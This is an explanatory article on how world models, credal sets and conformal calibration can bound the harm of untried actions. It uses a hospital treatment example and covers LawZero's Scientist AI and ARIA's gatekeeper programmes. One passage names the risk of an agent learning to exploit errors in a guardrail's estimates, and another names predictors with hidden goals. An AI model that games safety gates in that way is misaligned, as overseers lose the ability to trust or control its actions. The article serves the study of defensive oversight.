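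The agent's goal was to collect high rewards, but a reward above a set threshold made the bandit explode, which destroyed the agent and ended the episode. Episodes lasted up to 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes. A guardrail rejected any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a harm limit.

With a cut-off near 0, the guardrail kept many theories and rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. It rejected few arms when the cut-off was near 1, and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a harm limit of 10% per step, deaths came so early that reward began to fall. At intermediate cut-offs, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average harm probability.

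The number of deaths also depended on the harm limit. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths at a limit of 10%, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

In a separate test without a guardrail, the bound was at or above the true harm probability far more often than the theorem promised. But for arms with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when the cut-off was high. Good results on safer arms hid these failures in the overall rate, much as good average coverage can hide failures in a small group of patients.

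The experiment gives a fair picture of how much caution reduces performance under favourable conditions. The true theory was always among the 1,024, the prior was correct, and there were few enough theories to compare them all. A world model for a hospital would have far too many theories to list. Bengio and colleagues name several unsolved problems, including how to estimate the posterior, how to find the most cautious plausible theory quickly, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the estimates.

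### Credal sets

The theories that the method keeps form a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all treated as possible. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) studies how to turn such sets into predictions. Suppose that for one patient, the credal set puts the probability of mild harm between 60% and 70%, of moderate harm between 30% and 40%, and of severe harm between 0% and 10%. If the true distribution is in the set, the prediction "mild or moderate" is right with probability at least 90% for this particular patient. This is called conditional coverage, and conformal prediction alone cannot usefully guarantee it.

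Without calibration, predictions from credal sets often miss their coverage target. Javanmardi and colleagues built credal sets from the outputs of several neural networks, using photographs, pairs of sentences and medical scans that many people had labelled. They treated the spread of labels for each item as its true distribution. The uncalibrated predictions reached the 90% coverage target for only 52% of the photographs, 61% of the sentence pairs and 33% of the scans.

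They then used conformal risk control to make the predictions cautious enough that at least 90% of items should reach the target, and 90% to 94% did. This made the predictions less informative, most of all for the scans, which had only two possible labels. The average prediction for a scan grew from 1.36 labels to 1.93, so most predictions allowed both.

A hospital could not copy this calibration exactly, because it sees one severity per patient instead of a distribution. When Javanmardi and colleagues calibrated with a single label per item, the shares were 52%, 90% and 77%. Their guarantee also assumes that new items are exchangeable with the calibration items, so a credal set that is reliable for A and B is not guaranteed to be reliable for C.

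### Adding a conformal margin to the world model

The hospital can combine the two approaches by using the world model for predictions and conformal prediction for the margin.

1. Fit the world model on the training records and keep the plausible theories.
2. For each patient and treatment, find the severity that each kept theory says the patient has a 90% chance of not exceeding. Take the highest of these as the model's upper limit. A less cautious version uses the 90% quantile of the posterior average.
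3. For each calibration record, subtract the upper limit for the treatment given from the actual severity.
4. Compute a separate margin for each treatment from these scores, with weights that correct for how doctors chose it.
5. Add the margin to the model's upper limit.

The table shows invented results for patient 4.

| Treatment | Model's upper limit | Share of past severities within the model's limits, after weighting | Margin | Calibrated bound |
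|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 78% | 9 | 39 |
| B | 28 | 70% | 14 | 42 |
| C | 35 | no records | none | none |

The model was overconfident about both A and B, and the margins correct for this. If ignorability and overlap hold and the weights are right, the calibrated bounds cover at least 90% of patients on average, even if every theory in the world model is false.

If the hospital used B's margin for C, it would be assuming that the model is no more wrong about C than about B. The bound would be 35 + 14 = 49, and a gate with a limit of 50 would allow the treatment. But every number in the table would be the same if C stopped the heart through a mechanism that the model omits. Treating the three drugs as exchangeable would not help much, since with only two calibrated drugs the best guarantee is 2 in 3.

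Borrowing a margin can even make the bound for C less safe than the model's own limit. Worst-case limits are sometimes higher than necessary for treatments with many records, which makes the margin negative. If the margin for B were −12, applying it to C would lower the limit from 35 to 23, even though the kept theories' predictions for C might still differ widely. A hospital that borrows margins should at least set negative ones to zero.

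The calibration records are a useful test of the world model. If the true theory were among those kept, the model's limits would hold for at least 90% of patients on each treatment. With enough records, the 78% for A and 70% for B therefore show that the method has dropped the true theory or never had it. The theorem then does not support the limit of 35 for C. A good result would have been weaker evidence, because records on A and B test only the parts of the model that affect those treatments. In the protein example, they test the effect of each protein separately but not of blocking both.

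### Filling gaps with simulated outcomes

A world model can also simulate outcomes for patients who did not receive a treatment. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (Farzaneh, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) uses these simulated outcomes when few patients have had that treatment. Its method, SP-CCI, works as follows for treatment B.

1. For every patient on A, simulate a severity under B.
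2. For a trial margin, compute the weighted share of simulated severities that fall outside the predicted range.
3. For every patient on B, simulate a severity as well. Compare how often the simulated and the real severities fall outside the range, and use the difference to correct the share from step 2.
4. Add an allowance for sampling error, and choose the smallest margin for which the total is within the permitted error rate.

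Suppose 6% of the simulated severities for patients on A fall outside the range. Among patients on B, after weighting, 7% of simulated severities and 11% of real ones fall outside it. The simulator therefore understates the miss rate by 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 6% + 4% = 10%. If the weights are right, this estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the simulator is. An accurate simulator makes the estimate more precise, because the correction then varies little from patient to patient.

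Farzaneh and colleagues tested the method on data about premature infants with simulated outcomes, aiming for 85% coverage. The average range was 20.2 wide with ordinary weighted calibration, 3.5 with the best simulator, and 3.9 with LLaMA-2, a general language model not trained on these data. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because an appendix gives a width of 14.3 instead of 3.5 for what appears to be the same setting.

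A second test used data on twins and a simulator that other researchers had trained. One typical run had 63 treated cases and 11,921 untreated ones. With a 90% target, the average width of the range fell from 19.8 to 1.10, and coverage fell from 99.8% to 93.1%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the described method. The stated rule for assigning treatment would treat about a third of cases, not 63. With 63 treated cases and the 10% failure allowance used elsewhere in the paper, the sampling allowance would be at least 13.5 percentage points, which exceeds the permitted 10% of misses. The results support the idea that good simulations can narrow a range, but they don't establish by how much.

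Step 3 cannot correct the estimate for treatment C because there are no real severities to compare with the simulated ones. The uncorrected estimate, like the results of sandbox trials, describes the simulator.

### Calibrated world models in robotics

Much of the recent work on conformal calibration of world models is about robots. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) show that calibration can fail even when a new policy chooses only familiar actions. They used 192 recorded movements of a robot arm and a model that predicts what the arm's camera will show next. The calibration sample favoured small movements and the test sample favoured large ones, for which the model's errors were bigger. The model stayed the same, but its 90% prediction sets covered only 55.0% of outcomes.

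Weighting each record by how much more common it was under the new policy raised coverage to 91.0%. When a classifier estimated the weights from situations and actions, without outcomes, coverage was 90.9%. The weighting reduced the effective sample size from 500 to 73. Capping the weights at 5 raised it to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the capped weights no longer matched the new policy. The test and calibration movements all came from the same pool. The guarantee requires this kind of overlap, so it does not apply to actions that never occur in the calibration data.

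Other researchers use conformal prediction to decide when a world model is reliable enough to act on. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) comes close to the hybrid described above. It uses conformal prediction to set both the size of a credal set around the model's prediction and a threshold for flagging unfamiliar states. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) keeps the robot's planner inside the region that the calibration data cover. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a safety check on past action sequences that caused a spill, so that the check accepts a new spill-causing sequence with probability at most α.

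These guarantees all assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, and none covers an action unlike those already tried. Keeping a planner inside the calibrated region would simply block treatment C.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses the world model only to rank actions. A fixed safety filter with no learned parts decides which actions are allowed, and only this filter has a guarantee. Engineers can write such a filter when they can specify the limits of a machine's safe operation, but nobody can write one for a drug whose effects on patients are unknown.

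### What each guarantee depends on

The Bayesian, credal and conformal guarantees all use probabilities, but 90% means something different in each.

| | Bayesian average | Worst case over a credal set | Conformal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The prior correctly describes how likely each possible world is | The true distribution is in the set | New cases are exchangeable with calibration cases, or the correct weights are known |
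| What the 90% averages over | Worlds drawn from the prior, and outcomes within them | Possible outcomes of the case at hand | New cases and calibration sets |
| Typical failure | The prior gives a dangerous theory too little weight | The set omits the truth, or is so wide that the bound is vacuous | Errors concentrate in one group, or new cases differ from old ones |
| Result for treatment C | A number that depends on the prior | A number that depends on what the set includes | No informative bound |

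If nature drew the world at random from the hospital's prior, Bayesian 90% ranges would contain the outcome 90% of the time, even for C. But all the patients live in the same world. If C stops the heart in that world, the range for C can be wrong for nearly all of them, and giving this theory 1% in the prior does not prevent that.

The credal guarantee does not average over worlds, so it is stronger when its assumption holds. A larger credal set makes the assumption safer but the bound less useful. A set that includes every possible effect of C gives only the trivial bound that the probability of harm is at most 1, as in the two-worlds proof.

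### Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI

Two research programmes aim to build safety checks around world models. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing Scientist AI, a system that estimates how probable statements are without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes using it to judge whether another AI system's actions may cause harm and block those that might. Training rewards the predictor for hypotheses that explain the data, never for the consequences of its answers. It also teaches the predictor to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can learn from human writing without accepting every claim in it.

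*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that, under stated conditions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. Its cases for accuracy and for safety both depend on the predictor approximating a Bayesian posterior. LawZero says that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The safety case would therefore not rule out an honest but wrong prediction that C is safe.

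ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, funds a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. Its original 2024 plan was to show that powerful AI could work under "gatekeeper" systems that check its actions. According to the current programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and AI has advanced faster than expected. ARIA has therefore moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for formal modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application.

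The thesis still includes much of what a gate for untried actions would need. It calls for models that can express both Bayesian uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can assign a single probability. One type of specification it describes limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A proof that C meets this limit would be valid relative to the formal model, so if the model is wrong about C, the proof could be irrelevant to patients.

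Neither LawZero's statement nor ARIA's thesis describes a conformal calibration step, or a way to check a harm estimate for an action before anyone has tried it. ARIA plans to monitor, while a system is running, whether new observations agree with the model. For treatment C, the first such observation would come from the first patient to receive it.
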